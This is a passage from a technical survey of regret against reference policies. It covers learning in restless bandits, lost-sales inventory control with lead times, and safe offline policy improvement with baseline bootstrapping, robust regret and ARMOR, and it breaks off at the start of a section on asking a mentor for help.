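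R(θ*) ≤ (Bayesian regret)/q.

If two systems are equally likely, regret is never negative, and the average regret is 5, then neither system can have regret above 10. If regret could be negative, regrets of 1,000 and −990 would also average 5. Jung and Tewari therefore use the average to bound each system's regret only when the reference is the optimal policy, which no learner can beat.

The myopic policy shows why the condition matters, because a learner with incorrect parameter estimates can earn more than it does. The earlier example has a persistent channel and a channel that is good half the time. With the true parameters, the myopic policy stops using the persistent channel after one failure and earns 0.5 per step in the long run. If the learner wrongly believes that the other channel is good only 40 percent of the time, the same mapping sends it back to the persistent channel two steps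 after each failure, when its estimated probability that the persistent channel is good reaches 0.42. The learner then earns 0.559 per step in the long run, so its regret is negative.

(With fixed channels as the reference, the argument still works for this particular learner, since it never does anything but use fixed channels.)

Dividing by q can also make the bound useless in practice. With four channels and nine values for each of eight parameters, q is 1 in 43 million. The bound for a single system still grows as √(T log T), but it is 43 million times the average bound. The second simulation is more encouraging, because the probability that the learner assigned to the true parameters rose steadily even though Jung and Tewari had fixed them in advance.

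### Later guarantees

Many systems never restart, and Jung and colleagues explain that an optimal policy for the long-run average may then not exist. This is a second reason why a computable mapping is useful. Their learner sets its own episodes, drawing new parameters when the current episode has lasted longer than the previous one or when its number of observations of some channel in some situation has doubled. Its Bayesian regret is of order √T log T.

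*On learning Whittle index policy for restless bandits with scalable regret* (Akbarzadeh and Mahajan, 2022) uses the Whittle policy as the reference and allows arms with many states. The learner can see the state of every arm. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm would treat ten arms with five states each as one process with nearly 10 million states, and its regret bound would grow with that number. The paper's bound grows with the total number of states across the arms, which is 50 in this example, and with √(T log T). It requires every arm to have a well-defined Whittle index for all the parameters the learner considers possible, which is often hard to prove.

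Other researchers calculate regret differently. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (Shisher, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compares policies in Whittle's relaxed problem, following the earlier UCWhittle algorithm. This makes the analysis manageable, but the relaxed problem lets a transmitter exceed its limit at one step and make up for it at another. A real transmitter cannot do this, so the calculated regret may differ from the reward it actually loses. The paper's algorithm handles channels whose parameters drift by using only recent episodes. Its regret over E episodes is of order E^(2/3)V^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, where V is the total drift. *Non-Stationary Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Provable Guarantee* (Hung, Hsieh and Wang, 2025) studies drift without restarts and obtains regret of order T^(3/4), also under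 a relaxed definition.

Ornee, Kam and Shroff (2026), in *Online Scheduling for Throughput Maximization of Time-varying Markovian Channels with Unknown Statistics*, again measure regret against the optimal policy. Their base station serves some of its users at each step, using a heuristic that chooses those for whom transmitting now has the largest advantage over waiting. They prove regret of order √(E log E) over E episodes, but only as the number of users tends to infinity. With a fixed number U of users, the gap between this heuristic and the optimum adds a term of order E/√U, which grows linearly with the number of episodes. Adding users reduces this term but increases the other, which is proportional to U.

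Better heuristics can reduce that gap. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) studies a method that plans several steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. The method is nearly optimal when the parameters are known and there are many arms, even if the arms all differ, so it is a natural candidate for μ.

Regret can grow more slowly when the reference policy is weaker. If the learner sees only the states of the arms it plays, regret of order √T relative to the best policy of any kind is unavoidable in general. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (Hira, Boone and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the best single arm as the reference, and its algorithm has nearly logarithmic regret although it sees only rewards. The paper also describes a class of restless bandits,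 called self-degrading, in which staying with one arm is optimal in the long run. On Jung and Tewari's four channels, by contrast, staying with one arm would give up about a tenth of the reward.

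## Ordering stock when unmet demand is lost

When a shop runs out of a product, customers often buy it elsewhere, and the shop never learns how many sales it missed. Here too, researchers usually can't find the optimal policy, so they compare learning algorithms with the best policy in a simple family. Which family makes a good reference depends on how long deliveries take and how much it costs to run out.

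At each step, the shop places an order, which arrives L steps later. L is called the lead time. The order placed L steps earlier then arrives, and the shop sells its stock until it has met the demand or has nothing left. It pays a holding cost h for each unsold unit and a penalty p for each unit of unmet demand. With I units in stock and demand D, the cost of the step is

h × max(I − D, 0) + p × max(D − I, 0).

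Demand at each step is an independent draw from a distribution that the shop doesn't know. If the shop has 5 units and sells all 5, demand could have been 5 or 50. The shop can therefore learn about high demand only by stocking a lot, which is expensive if demand is low. As *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (2026) explains, the stock level determines both the current cost and what the shop can learn from the step.

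### Why the optimal policy is poorly understood

If customers were willing to wait, the shop could choose today's order using only its total stock, including outstanding orders, minus the units it owed to customers. The arrival dates of outstanding orders would not matter because they would all arrive before today's order. When sales are lost, the dates do matter. Suppose the shelves are empty, 6 units are on their way, and a new order would take five days. If the 6 units arrive tomorrow, the shop may sell them all before the new order comes. If they arrive in four days, the shop loses the sales in between and may still have most of the 6 units when the new order comes.

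An optimal policy therefore has to take account of every outstanding order. Goldberg, Katz-Rogozhnikov and colleagues (2018) report in *Asymptotic Optimality of Constant-Order Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Models* that Zipkin (2008), in *Old and New Methods for Lost-Sales Inventory Systems*, had to solve a problem with 228,581 states for a lead time of four. A computer can handle that many states, but the number grows exponentially with the lead time, and the calculation becomes extremely difficult even for lead times below ten. Goldberg and colleagues call the optimal policy "poorly understood" in general.

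### Base-stock and constant-order policies

Under a base-stock policy, the shop orders enough at each step to bring the total of its stock and outstanding orders up to a fixed target. If the target is 12 and the shop has 4 units in stock and outstanding orders of 3 and 2, it orders 3 more. Once the total has reached the target, each order replaces what the shop sold in the previous step.

A constant-order policy orders the same quantity r at every step, regardless of stock. This quantity must be below average demand, or stock would grow without limit. In the long run the shop sells an average of r units per step and loses the rest of the demand, so its average cost is h times the average leftover stock plus p times the gap between average demand and r. The lead time doesn't affect this cost, because every delivery is the same size no matter when the shop ordered it.

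Suppose demand is 2 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, h is 1, p is 4, and the shop must order whole units. The best constant order is 1 unit. It leaves 0.5 units unsold and loses 0.5 sales per step on average, so it costs 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5. The cost of the best base-stock policy rises with the lead time:

| Lead time | Best target | Cost per step, best base-stock | Cost per step, best constant order |
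|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.90 | 2.50 |
| 12 | 18 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 26 | 2.61 | 2.50 |

In this example, the constant order becomes cheaper at a lead time of 14. Goldberg and colleagues report that Martin Reiman had proved that such a critical lead time exists in a closely related model. They prove that the best constant-order policy becomes nearly optimal as the lead time grows. A base-stock policy adjusts its order to today's sales, but that order arrives L steps later. If L is large, so much random demand occurs in the meantime that "being smart" about the order "provides almost no benefit".

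A high penalty favours the base-stock policy. If we raise p from 4 to 40 at a lead time of 20, the constant order costs 20.5 per step, while a base-stock policy with a target of 42 never runs out after its first delivery and costs 10.5. *Asymptotic Optimality of Order-Up-To Policies in Lost Sales Inventory Systems* shows that for many demand distributions, the relative gap between the best base-stock policy and the optimum tends to zero as the penalty grows relative to the holding cost.

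Neither result guarantees a good reference policy for a particular shop. Zipkin tested several heuristics and found that the standard base-stock policy "performs badly". Goldberg and colleagues report that in those tests, with a lead time of four, the constant-order policy cost at most 1.12 times the optimum in 38 percent of cases, but up to twice the optimum in others.

A third family, projected inventory level policies, may suit both situations. Such a policy estimates how much stock will be left when the new order arrives, and orders enough to raise that estimate to a target. *Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* (2021) proves that these policies are nearly optimal for high penalties and, if demand has an exponential distribution, for long lead times. *Asymptotic Optimality of Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* (Moradi,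 Arts and Drent, 2025) extends the second result to much more general demand distributions, provided the penalty is large enough.

### Learning the best target

Agrawal and Jia (2019), in *Learning in structured MDPs with convex cost functions*, use the best base-stock policy as the reference. They justify the choice by noting that the penalty is typically much larger than the holding cost in practice. Let λ(x) be the long-run average cost per step of the policy with target x, and let U be the largest target under consideration. Their regret is

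Reg(T) = 𝔼[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T] − T × min over x in [0, U] of λ(x),

where C_t is the learner's cost at step t.

The shop can't observe this cost in full because it doesn't see lost sales. Agrawal and Jia subtract p times the demand from the cost, which leaves h times the unsold stock minus p times the units sold. If the shop has 5 units, demand is 8 and p is 4, the true cost is 12 and the adjusted cost is −20. The shop can calculate the adjusted cost without knowing that demand was 8. Since demand doesn't depend on the policy, the adjustment lowers the expected cost of every policy by the same amount and leaves regret unchanged.

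The learner then needs to find the best target without testing every one. This is possible because λ(x) is convex if there is some chance of zero demand, so its graph has no separate dips in which a search could get stuck. If a target of 30 costs more than a target of 20, every target above 30 costs at least as much as 30. The algorithm starts with the interval from 0 to U and repeats these steps:

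1. It orders nothing until stock and outstanding orders have fallen to the point a quarter of the way along the interval.
2. It uses the targets at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the interval, in that order, for the same number of steps each.
3. It calculates a confidence interval for the average cost of each target.
4. If one of the outer targets is clearly worse than another target, it discards the quarter of the interval beyond it. Otherwise, it repeats the test with four times as many steps.

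For an interval from 0 to 40, the method tests targets of 10, 20 and 30. If 30 is clearly too expensive, it keeps the interval from 0 to 30 and next tests 7.5, 15 and 22.5. Because it tests the targets in increasing order, the shop never has to wait for stock to run down between them.

The lead time complicates these tests because each target inherits stock and outstanding orders from the one before. Earlier proofs handled this using the time it takes two copies of the shop, with different starting stock but the same target, to reach exactly the same state. This is certain to happen after L steps in a row without demand. If zero demand has probability 1/4, the chance of such a run is 1 in 256 for a lead time of four and about 1 in a million for a lead time of ten. The resulting regret bounds grew exponentially with L.

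Agrawal and Jia instead compare the total sales of the two copies. One copy may sell more for a while because more of its stock is already on the shelves, but it then has less on the way, and the other copy catches up. Total sales never differ by more than three times the target, however long the copies run. The difference in total cost is at most 36 × max(h, p) × L × x, which is linear in the lead time. For large T, this gives a regret bound of order

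(L + 1) × max(h, p) × U × √T,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The √T rate is the best possible. *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025) later obtained a bound that is also linear in L, using the fact that data from a high target reveal what lower targets would have cost.

The constants in Agrawal and Jia's algorithm are too large for a shop to use unchanged. With p = 4, h = 1, L = 4 and U = 20, the average costs of two targets can differ by at most 80. The confidence intervals only become narrower than 80 after the shop has used each target for more than 100 million steps. The proof shows how regret grows with the lead time and the horizon, but a shop would need much narrower intervals to learn anything in a realistic time.

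### Long-run averages and same-horizon comparisons

Agrawal and Jia's definition subtracts T times the reference's long-run average cost, not its expected cost over the same T steps. The two differ because the shop starts with no stock and no outstanding orders, so it has nothing to sell for the first L steps, whatever it does.

With a lead time of one in the example above, the best target is 4 and its long-run average cost is 1. A shop that uses this target from the start loses all demand at the first step, at an expected cost of 6. The second step, when the whole initial order arrives, costs 2.5, and each later step costs 1 on average. Over 100 steps the policy costs 106.5, so under Agrawal and Jia's definition the reference policy has a regret of 6.5 relative to itself.

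They also give an alternative definition, which subtracts the reference's expected cost over the same T steps, starting from the same empty shop. The lost sales in the first L steps then cancel, and the reference has zero regret. In the example, a learner with a cost of 120 over 100 steps has a regret of 20 under the main definition and 13.5 under the alternative. The difference can be larger with longer lead times. With a lead time of four, the first four steps cost 24, while four steps at the best target's long-run average would cost 7.6.

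The choice of definition has little effect on long-run guarantees. Agrawal and Jia show that their bound has the same order under both definitions, and their result on different starting states implies that the expected gap between the two doesn't grow with T. But for a shop that plans to sell a product for only a few steps, the start-up cost could exceed any savings from learning.

Even under the alternative definition, the reference is the target with the lowest long-run average cost, which may not be the best target for a short horizon. Over two steps in the example, the reference target of 4 costs 8.5 and a target of 2 costs 6.5, so a learner that used 2 would have negative regret.

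Goldberg and colleagues remove the start-up effect differently. They ignore costs in the first L steps, which no order can influence, and count costs for L steps after the last order, so that every order has time to arrive.

### From a heuristic back to the optimum

If we know how far a reference is from the optimum, we can turn regret relative to the reference into regret relative to the optimal policy. Let λ_ref be the reference's long-run average cost and λ_opt the lowest that any policy can achieve. Then

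𝔼[total cost] − Tλ_opt = (𝔼[total cost] − Tλ_ref) + T(λ_ref − λ_opt).

The first term on the right is regret relative to the reference, and a learning algorithm can make it sublinear. The second term grows linearly with T unless the reference is optimal or gets closer to the optimum as some other quantity grows.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Order for Inventory Systems with Lost Sales and Uncertain Supplies*, apply this to constant-order policies. Their algorithm starts with a list of possible order quantities and always orders the largest one still on the list. If stock remains at the end of a step, the shop knows the demand exactly and can calculate what would have happened with smaller deliveries. If the stock runs out, it would also have run out with smaller deliveries. The algorithm can therefore estimate the cost of every quantity on the list without trying each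 one. It removes those that are clearly worse than the best. It also allows for suppliers who deliver less than the shop ordered.

Each change in the order quantity takes L steps to have an effect, but the algorithm makes only about log T changes. Its regret relative to the best constant order is therefore of order L + √T, ignoring logarithms, instead of L√T. With L = 10 and T = 10,000, L + √T is 110 and L√T is 1,000. The algorithm may still cost more than Agrawal and Jia's, because the two regrets are measured against different reference policies. In the earlier example with a lead time of four, the best constant order costs 0.6 more per step than the best base-stock policy, or 6,000 more over 10,000 steps.

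For long lead times, however, the constant order is also close to the optimum. Xin and Goldberg (2014), in *Optimality gap of constant-order policies decays exponentially in the lead time*, prove that its gap to the optimal long-run cost shrinks at least as fast as γ^L, where γ is a number below 1 that depends on demand and costs. Chen and colleagues use a later version of this result that allows for uncertain supply. Their regret relative to the optimal long-run average is at most of order

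L + √T + Tγ^L,

again ignoring logarithms.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the constants are 1. For T = 10,000, the last term is 625 with a lead time of four, 78 with seven and 10 with ten, so it falls below √T, which is 100, once the lead time reaches seven. For T = 1,000,000, the lead time must be at least ten for the term to fall below √T. In general, the lead time L must grow at least in proportion to log T to keep the term below √T, and for a fixed lead time the bound is linear in T. Xin and Goldberg show that a higher penalty relative to the holding cost can bring γ closer to 1, so the lead time may have to be even longer.

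The same argument is less useful for base-stock policies. Their relative gap to the optimum shrinks as the penalty p rises, but Agrawal and Jia's regret bound is proportional to p once p exceeds h. If the best base-stock policy isn't optimal at a given penalty, the second term still grows linearly in T.

### When demand changes

The best target in December may be far too high in January. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio, 2026) divides the horizon into S periods, each with its own demand distribution. The shop knows neither the distributions nor when they change. The reference uses the best target for the current distribution at every step. Regret is the sum over all steps of the long-run average cost of the learner's target minus that of the reference's target.

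The table shows how their regret bounds grow with S and T, and gives values for four periods and 10,000 steps. It leaves out logarithms and the effects of stock limits, costs and lead time.

| Setting | Regret bound | S = 4, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers wait, any lead time | √(ST) | 200 |
| Lost sales, no lead time | √(ST) | 200 |
| Lost sales with a lead time, S known | S^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 737 |
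| Lost sales with a lead time, S unknown | smaller of S T^(2/3) and S^(1/2) T^(3/4) | 1,857 |

Unseen demand worsens the rate only when there is also a lead time, and a lead time does not worsen it when customers wait. A shop would like to try a high target occasionally to notice whether demand has risen. Without a lead time, it can quickly return to its usual target and continue measuring costs. With a lead time, each time it lowers the target, it must stop measuring until the extra stock and outstanding orders clear.

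Amiri and colleagues use convexity to avoid these trials. Their algorithm keeps its target slightly above the one that looks best. Suppose a target of 20 looks best, with an average cost of 10, and the algorithm uses 25, which costs 11. If demand rises and the best target becomes 40, convexity implies that a target of 25 can no longer cost more than a target of 20. At least one of the two costs must have changed, and the shop can estimate both without trying a target above 25. But using a target above the one that looks best adds to the shop's costs, and a small change in costs takes a long time to detect. It is not known whether another algorithm could do better when sales are lost and deliveries take time.

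In simulations of 10,000 steps with lead times of up to five, the new algorithms had much lower regret than existing methods that were not given the times of demand changes. The comparison included a version of Agrawal and Jia's algorithm that was given the number of changes and restarted at regular intervals.

This measure of regret leaves out some of the cost of adapting. When a shop lowers its target from 40 to 10, it may pay to store the extra units for many steps, but the measure counts only the long-run average cost of a target of 10 from the moment of the switch. Amiri and colleagues also analyse regret based on the learner's actual expected costs. The bounds keep the same order in S and T when there is no lead time or when the algorithm knows the number of changes. If there is a lead time and the algorithm doesn't know that number, the bound for lost sales can gain a further term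 for the cost of moving between targets.

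## Replacing a policy in use on the evidence of past data

A shop can test different stock targets and see what each one costs, but many organisations can't experiment like this. A hospital may have years of records from its current treatment rule and want a better one without trying out candidates on patients to find out which are worse. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that in clinical tests and crop management the results of a treatment may take years to appear, so a bad policy could also stay in use for years.

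The natural reference is the current policy, and the organisation wants a replacement whose regret relative to it is zero or negative. Researchers call this problem safe policy improvement. "Safe" means only that the new policy earns at least as much as the old one, not that either is harmless. The organisation can't collect more data when it is unsure, whereas an algorithm that protects a default policy during live tests can.

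### The smallest gain over the current policy

The records don't identify the environment, but they do rule out many possibilities. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start by estimating the probability of each transition from the recorded frequencies. For each state and action, they then allow any set of probabilities whose absolute differences from the estimates add up to at most

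e = √((2/n) ln(S A 2^S / δ)).

Here n is the number of times the records contain that action in that state, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the true environment falls outside the allowed set. With 50 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, e is 0.93 for an action with 100 records. The differences add up to at most 2, so with 21 records or fewer the formula rules nothing out.

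If ρ is the current policy, Petrik and colleagues look for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over E of [V(π, E) − V(ρ, E)],

where E ranges over all the allowed environments. In other words, they maximise the smallest gain over the current policy. The result is never negative, because keeping ρ gives a gain of exactly zero in every environment.

The usual test is stricter. It accepts a new policy only if its worst value is at least as high as the current policy's best value, even if those two values come from different environments. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two possible environments and two alternatives, which we can call A and B:

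| Policy | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Smallest gain over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A or B with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Policy A gains only in environment 1 and policy B only in environment 2, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between them by coin toss gains 0.5 on average in either environment. The best policy for a known environment never needs to randomise, but here randomising protects against not knowing which environment is true.

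The current policy fails the usual test against itself, because its worst value, 1, is below its best, 2. The coin toss also fails, because its worst value is only 1.5, although it is better than the current policy in both environments. B's worst value equals the current policy's best value of 2, so B passes only if the test accepts ties.

(Petrik and colleagues' general theory uses discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, so a reward t steps ahead counts for only γ^t of its amount, where γ is usually just below 1. In this example γ is 1 and the process ends after a few steps, so the values are ordinary finite-horizon totals.)

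The usual test can reject a policy that is certainly better if both policies' returns depend on the same unknown, as in the earlier bandit example with uncertain demand. In another of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the new policy earns 1 more than the current one in either environment, but the test rejects it because its worst value, −9, is below the current policy's best, 10.

### Why the exact problem is hard

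Finding the worst value of a single policy is fairly easy, because backward induction can pick the worst allowed transitions one state at a time. This doesn't work for the difference between two policies' values. A transition to a bad state lowers the new policy's value, but it may lower the current policy's value even more. The worst choice in one state therefore depends on what both policies do in the other states.

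Petrik and colleagues prove that even computing the smallest gain of one given policy is NP-hard. Their proof uses the satisfiability problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. They represent each variable by an uncertain transition and construct two policies whose values depend on these transitions. The new policy can have a value of −1 in an environment where the current policy has a value of 1 only if that environment's transitions correspond to an assignment that makes the formula true. A fast method for computing the smallest gain would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

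The problem becomes easy if the organisation knows exactly what happens when it follows the current policy. That policy then has the same value in every allowed environment, so maximising the smallest gain is the same as maximising the worst value. Petrik and colleagues' approximation assumes this by setting e to zero for the actions that the current policy takes, and it keeps the full uncertainty for all others. They argue that the records often come from the current policy, so its transitions are the best known, and that errors in those transitions often affect the current and new policies similarly.

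They tested the approximation on a simulated website with 36 customer states, averaging the results over 40 runs. With few records, it improved on the current policy significantly more than the other methods did. A method that trusted the estimated probabilities could do much worse than the current policy. The records came from random actions, so the approximation did well even without the extra data on the current policy that is supposed to justify it. In a second test, which involved buying and selling electricity using a battery, the approximation was best in most cases, but the results were averaged over only five runs.

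Laroche and colleagues left the approximation out of their comparisons. If the current policy randomises over every action, as theirs did, setting e to zero for its actions removes all the uncertainty. They also say that the approximation needs a further test to guarantee safety, and that this test always failed in their experiments.

### Keeping the current policy where records are scarce

Laroche and colleagues first consider how many records an organisation would need to trust the estimated probabilities everywhere. In one of their test problems, a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, the current policy has a value of 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.95, the organisation would need about 8.2 million records of every action in every state to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, a value within 0.1 of the optimum.

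Their method, baseline bootstrapping, changes the current policy only where there are enough records:

1. It marks every combination of state and action that appears fewer than a chosen number of times in the records.
2. It gives each marked action the same probability as the current policy does.
3. In each state, it gives all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
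4. It estimates the values again under the new policy and repeats step 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose the current policy chooses four actions in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the records contain them 50, 30, 15 and 5 times. With a threshold of 20, the last two actions keep their probabilities, and the better of the first two gets the remaining 0.8.

This is as fast as ordinary planning, and Laroche and colleagues prove a limit on how far the new policy can fall below the old one. But the limit is very loose. On the grid, with a threshold of 20 and 95 percent confidence, it allows a shortfall of more than 100, although no policy can earn more than 1. The support for thresholds of this size therefore comes from experiments.

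In those experiments, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records for each setting and averaged the worst 1 percent of results. On the grid, trusting the estimated probabilities improved on the current policy on average, but fairly often produced very bad policies, sometimes even with a lot of data. The current policy took some actions so rarely that the records contained them only once or twice, and a lucky result could make such an action look excellent. Baseline bootstrapping avoided these failures, apart from slight losses with low thresholds and only ten recorded episodes. A method that maximised the worst-case value stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of heading for the goal.

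The benefit of baseline bootstrapping depends on how good the current policy is. In randomly generated environments, when the current policy was already close to optimal, only baseline bootstrapping kept the worst results acceptable. When the current policy was barely better than random, baseline bootstrapping was too cautious with small amounts of data, and trusting the estimates worked better.

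A fixed threshold treats an action with 19 records very differently from one with 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) instead multiplies the change in each action's probability by that action's estimation error, and limits the sum of these products in each state. Moving 0.3 probability from an action with an error of 0.2 to one with an error of 0.5 adds 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21 to the sum. The new policy can therefore make small changes even where records are scarce.

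### Pessimism about the gain

Counting records for each state is impractical when there are very many states, as in robotics. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses neural networks instead. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed set of records. Many offline methods use absolute pessimism, which maximises a low estimate of the new policy's value. The paper proposes relative pessimism, which maximises a low estimate of the new policy's gain over the policy that produced the records. In the example with A and B, absolute pessimism chooses B, whose worst value is 2, while relative pessimism chooses the coin toss.

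The method trains two networks. The critic estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the actor is the new policy. Training pushes the critic towards estimates that fit the records but make the actor's choices look as bad as possible compared with the recorded actions. The actor then adjusts to do better under those estimates. A setting called β controls how much weight the fit to the records gets.

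With unlimited data, the new policy is no worse than the old one for any β. The true values fit the records perfectly, so the critic can always choose them, and its most pessimistic estimate of the gain can't be higher than the true gain. If the actor copies the old policy, the estimated gain is zero, whatever values the critic chooses. Since the actor maximises the estimated gain, that estimate is at least zero, and so is the true gain. When β is zero, the critic ignores the rewards and the actor learns to imitate the old policy. A user can therefore start with β at zero and raise it gradually until performance starts to fall.

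The table gives some of their results on D4RL, a collection of records from simulated robots. A random policy scores about 0 on D4RL and an expert scores about 100.

| Records | Policy that produced them | Relative pessimism | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
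| Relocate, human | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the middle two datasets, absolute pessimism produced a policy worse than the one it was meant to replace. Both methods failed on the human records. The guarantee assumes the actor can imitate the old policy, and Cheng and colleagues suspect it couldn't imitate the human one, because people may base their actions on more than the current state. The researchers chose β for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, which an organisation with only past records couldn't do.

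### What the records cover

A new policy can match the old one by copying it, but to match some other policy, a learner needs data on what that policy would do. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with a coverage coefficient C(π). It is at most the largest ratio between how often π would take an action in a state and how often the records contain it. With n records, their method's regret relative to any comparator π is at most of order

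(√C(π) + √C(ρ)) / √n,

leaving out factors that depend on the range of rewards, the discount factor and the number of candidate environments. The reference ρ can be any policy here, not just the one that produced the records.

If the comparator would take an action at half of all steps and the records contain it at 1 percent of steps, the ratio is 50. It may then take 50 times as many records to reduce the comparator's term in the bound to that of a fully covered policy. If the records never contain the action, the ratio is infinite, and more records of the same kind don't help.

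Longer horizons can make this problem much worse. Importance sampling, a common method, estimates a new policy's value by reweighting recorded episodes according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. Suppose the old policy picks one of two actions at random at each step, and the new policy always picks the first. Over 20 steps, only about one recorded episode in a million matches the new policy. Laroche and colleagues note that the amount of data such methods need can grow exponentially with the horizon.

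Bhardwaj and colleagues nevertheless prove that their method, ARMOR, is never worse than its reference, even if the data don't cover the reference at all. Like Petrik and colleagues, they maximise the smallest gain over the reference across all environments that fit the data, but they use neural networks. The learner must be able to look up the reference's action in any state, and the true environment must be one of the candidate environments.

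The ARMOR paper illustrates this with a row of five cells, where the agent starts in the middle. The left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end gives a reward of 1, but the data contain only moves to the left. An ordinary offline method learns to go left. If the reference policy always goes right, ARMOR goes right too, because some environment consistent with the data has a large reward at the right end, and any other policy would do worse than the reference in that environment.

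But ARMOR would also go right if the right end gave no reward. It would then get 0, the same as the reference, while going left would have given 0.1. Without coverage, ARMOR is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the reference. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore describe choosing the reference as choosing a learning goal, which the user has to do deliberately.

ARMOR was tested on 14 D4RL datasets against a reference policy trained on expert data, which was therefore likely to take actions missing from the datasets. ARMOR was clearly better than the reference on five datasets. On the other nine, the confidence intervals overlapped, and ARMOR was counted as no worse.

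No method can guarantee a gain if the current policy is optimal in even one environment that fits the records, because no other policy can beat it there. In the example with A and B, a method could guarantee a gain only because the current policy wasn't optimal in either environment. For the same reason, running ARMOR again with its own output as the reference guarantees no further gain.

### When the current policy has to be estimated

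Baseline bootstrapping copies the current policy's probabilities, but an organisation may not know them. Medical records, for example, show which treatments doctors chose but not the rule they followed. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates the probabilities from the recorded frequencies. If doctors gave a drug to 30 of 100 patients in the same state, the estimated probability of giving it in that state is 0.3.

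This adds to the possible shortfall a term that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded episodes. A higher threshold for changing the policy doesn't reduce this term, because even an exact copy of the estimated policy may be worse than the real one. Longer episodes don't reduce it either. Thousands of measurements from a few patients may still be poor evidence of how doctors treat patients in general.

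Simão and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 1,000 datasets of each size. The real policy had an average score of 2.27. A neural network trained to imitate it scored 1.47 when trained on 3,000 recorded steps and 1.88 when trained on 10,000. The table shows the average score of the new policies and, in brackets, the share that beat the real policy's average.

| Method | Current policy | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
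|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline bootstrapping | Known | 2.85 (93%) | 3.34 (99%) |
| Baseline bootstrapping | Estimated | 2.29 (58%) | 2.97 (97%) |
| Soft version | Known | 2.99 (99%) | 3.54 (100%) |
| Soft version | Estimated | 2.48 (76%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |

With 10,000 steps, not knowing the current policy made little difference to the chance of an improvement. With 3,000, ordinary baseline bootstrapping barely improved on the current policy. A standard deep-learning method that didn't use the current policy scored −0.77 and 0.25.

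### Recent work on scarce data and unsafe policies

The amount of data needed is still a major obstacle. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the number of records needed for a tight guarantee "prohibitively large". Knowing part of the environment reduces the amount needed. In Petrik and colleagues' battery problem, the physics of the battery was known, so the records were needed only to estimate how the electricity price moved between ten levels, instead of what happened after each of 1,000 combinations of state and action. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) builds on baseline bootstrapping and uses known structure in the environment to learn more from the same records.

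Baseline bootstrapping returns to the current policy wherever data are scarce, which is a bad idea if that policy is dangerous. Galesloot and colleagues therefore add a shield, which removes risky actions before learning starts. They use the records to calculate a range for each transition probability. For each action, they then work out the best chance of reaching a target afterward without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities in those ranges. They remove the action if its chance of failure is too high. The threshold was 20 percent in three of their four tests and 1 percent in the other.

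They also remove these actions from the current policy and divide the removed probability equally among the remaining actions. The shielded policy then becomes the reference for baseline bootstrapping. This changes the guarantee, because the original policy might have a higher return than the shielded one if some of the risky actions led to high rewards.

Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs, with the current policy estimated from the records. Shielding helped most when data were scarce and in the worst 1 percent of runs. In the largest test, a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1 percent of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one, for every amount of data. With plenty of data, runs with and without a shield usually performed about equally well. A shield also requires the user to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.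 Every unsafe state in these tests carried a negative reward, so avoiding danger also helped earn more reward, which may not be true elsewhere.

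## Learning from a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

A shield can keep an agent out of unsafe states only if someone can identify those states in advance. A self-driving car or a surgical robot may meet dangers that nobody listed and no records contain, and it may get only one chance to handle them. It could still ask a person what to do, and that person's policy then becomes the natural reference.

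### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty with a small example. At the first step, an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to Heaven, where every later step gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to Hell, where every later step gives a reward of 0. Neither state has an exit, and the agent doesn't know which action leads where.

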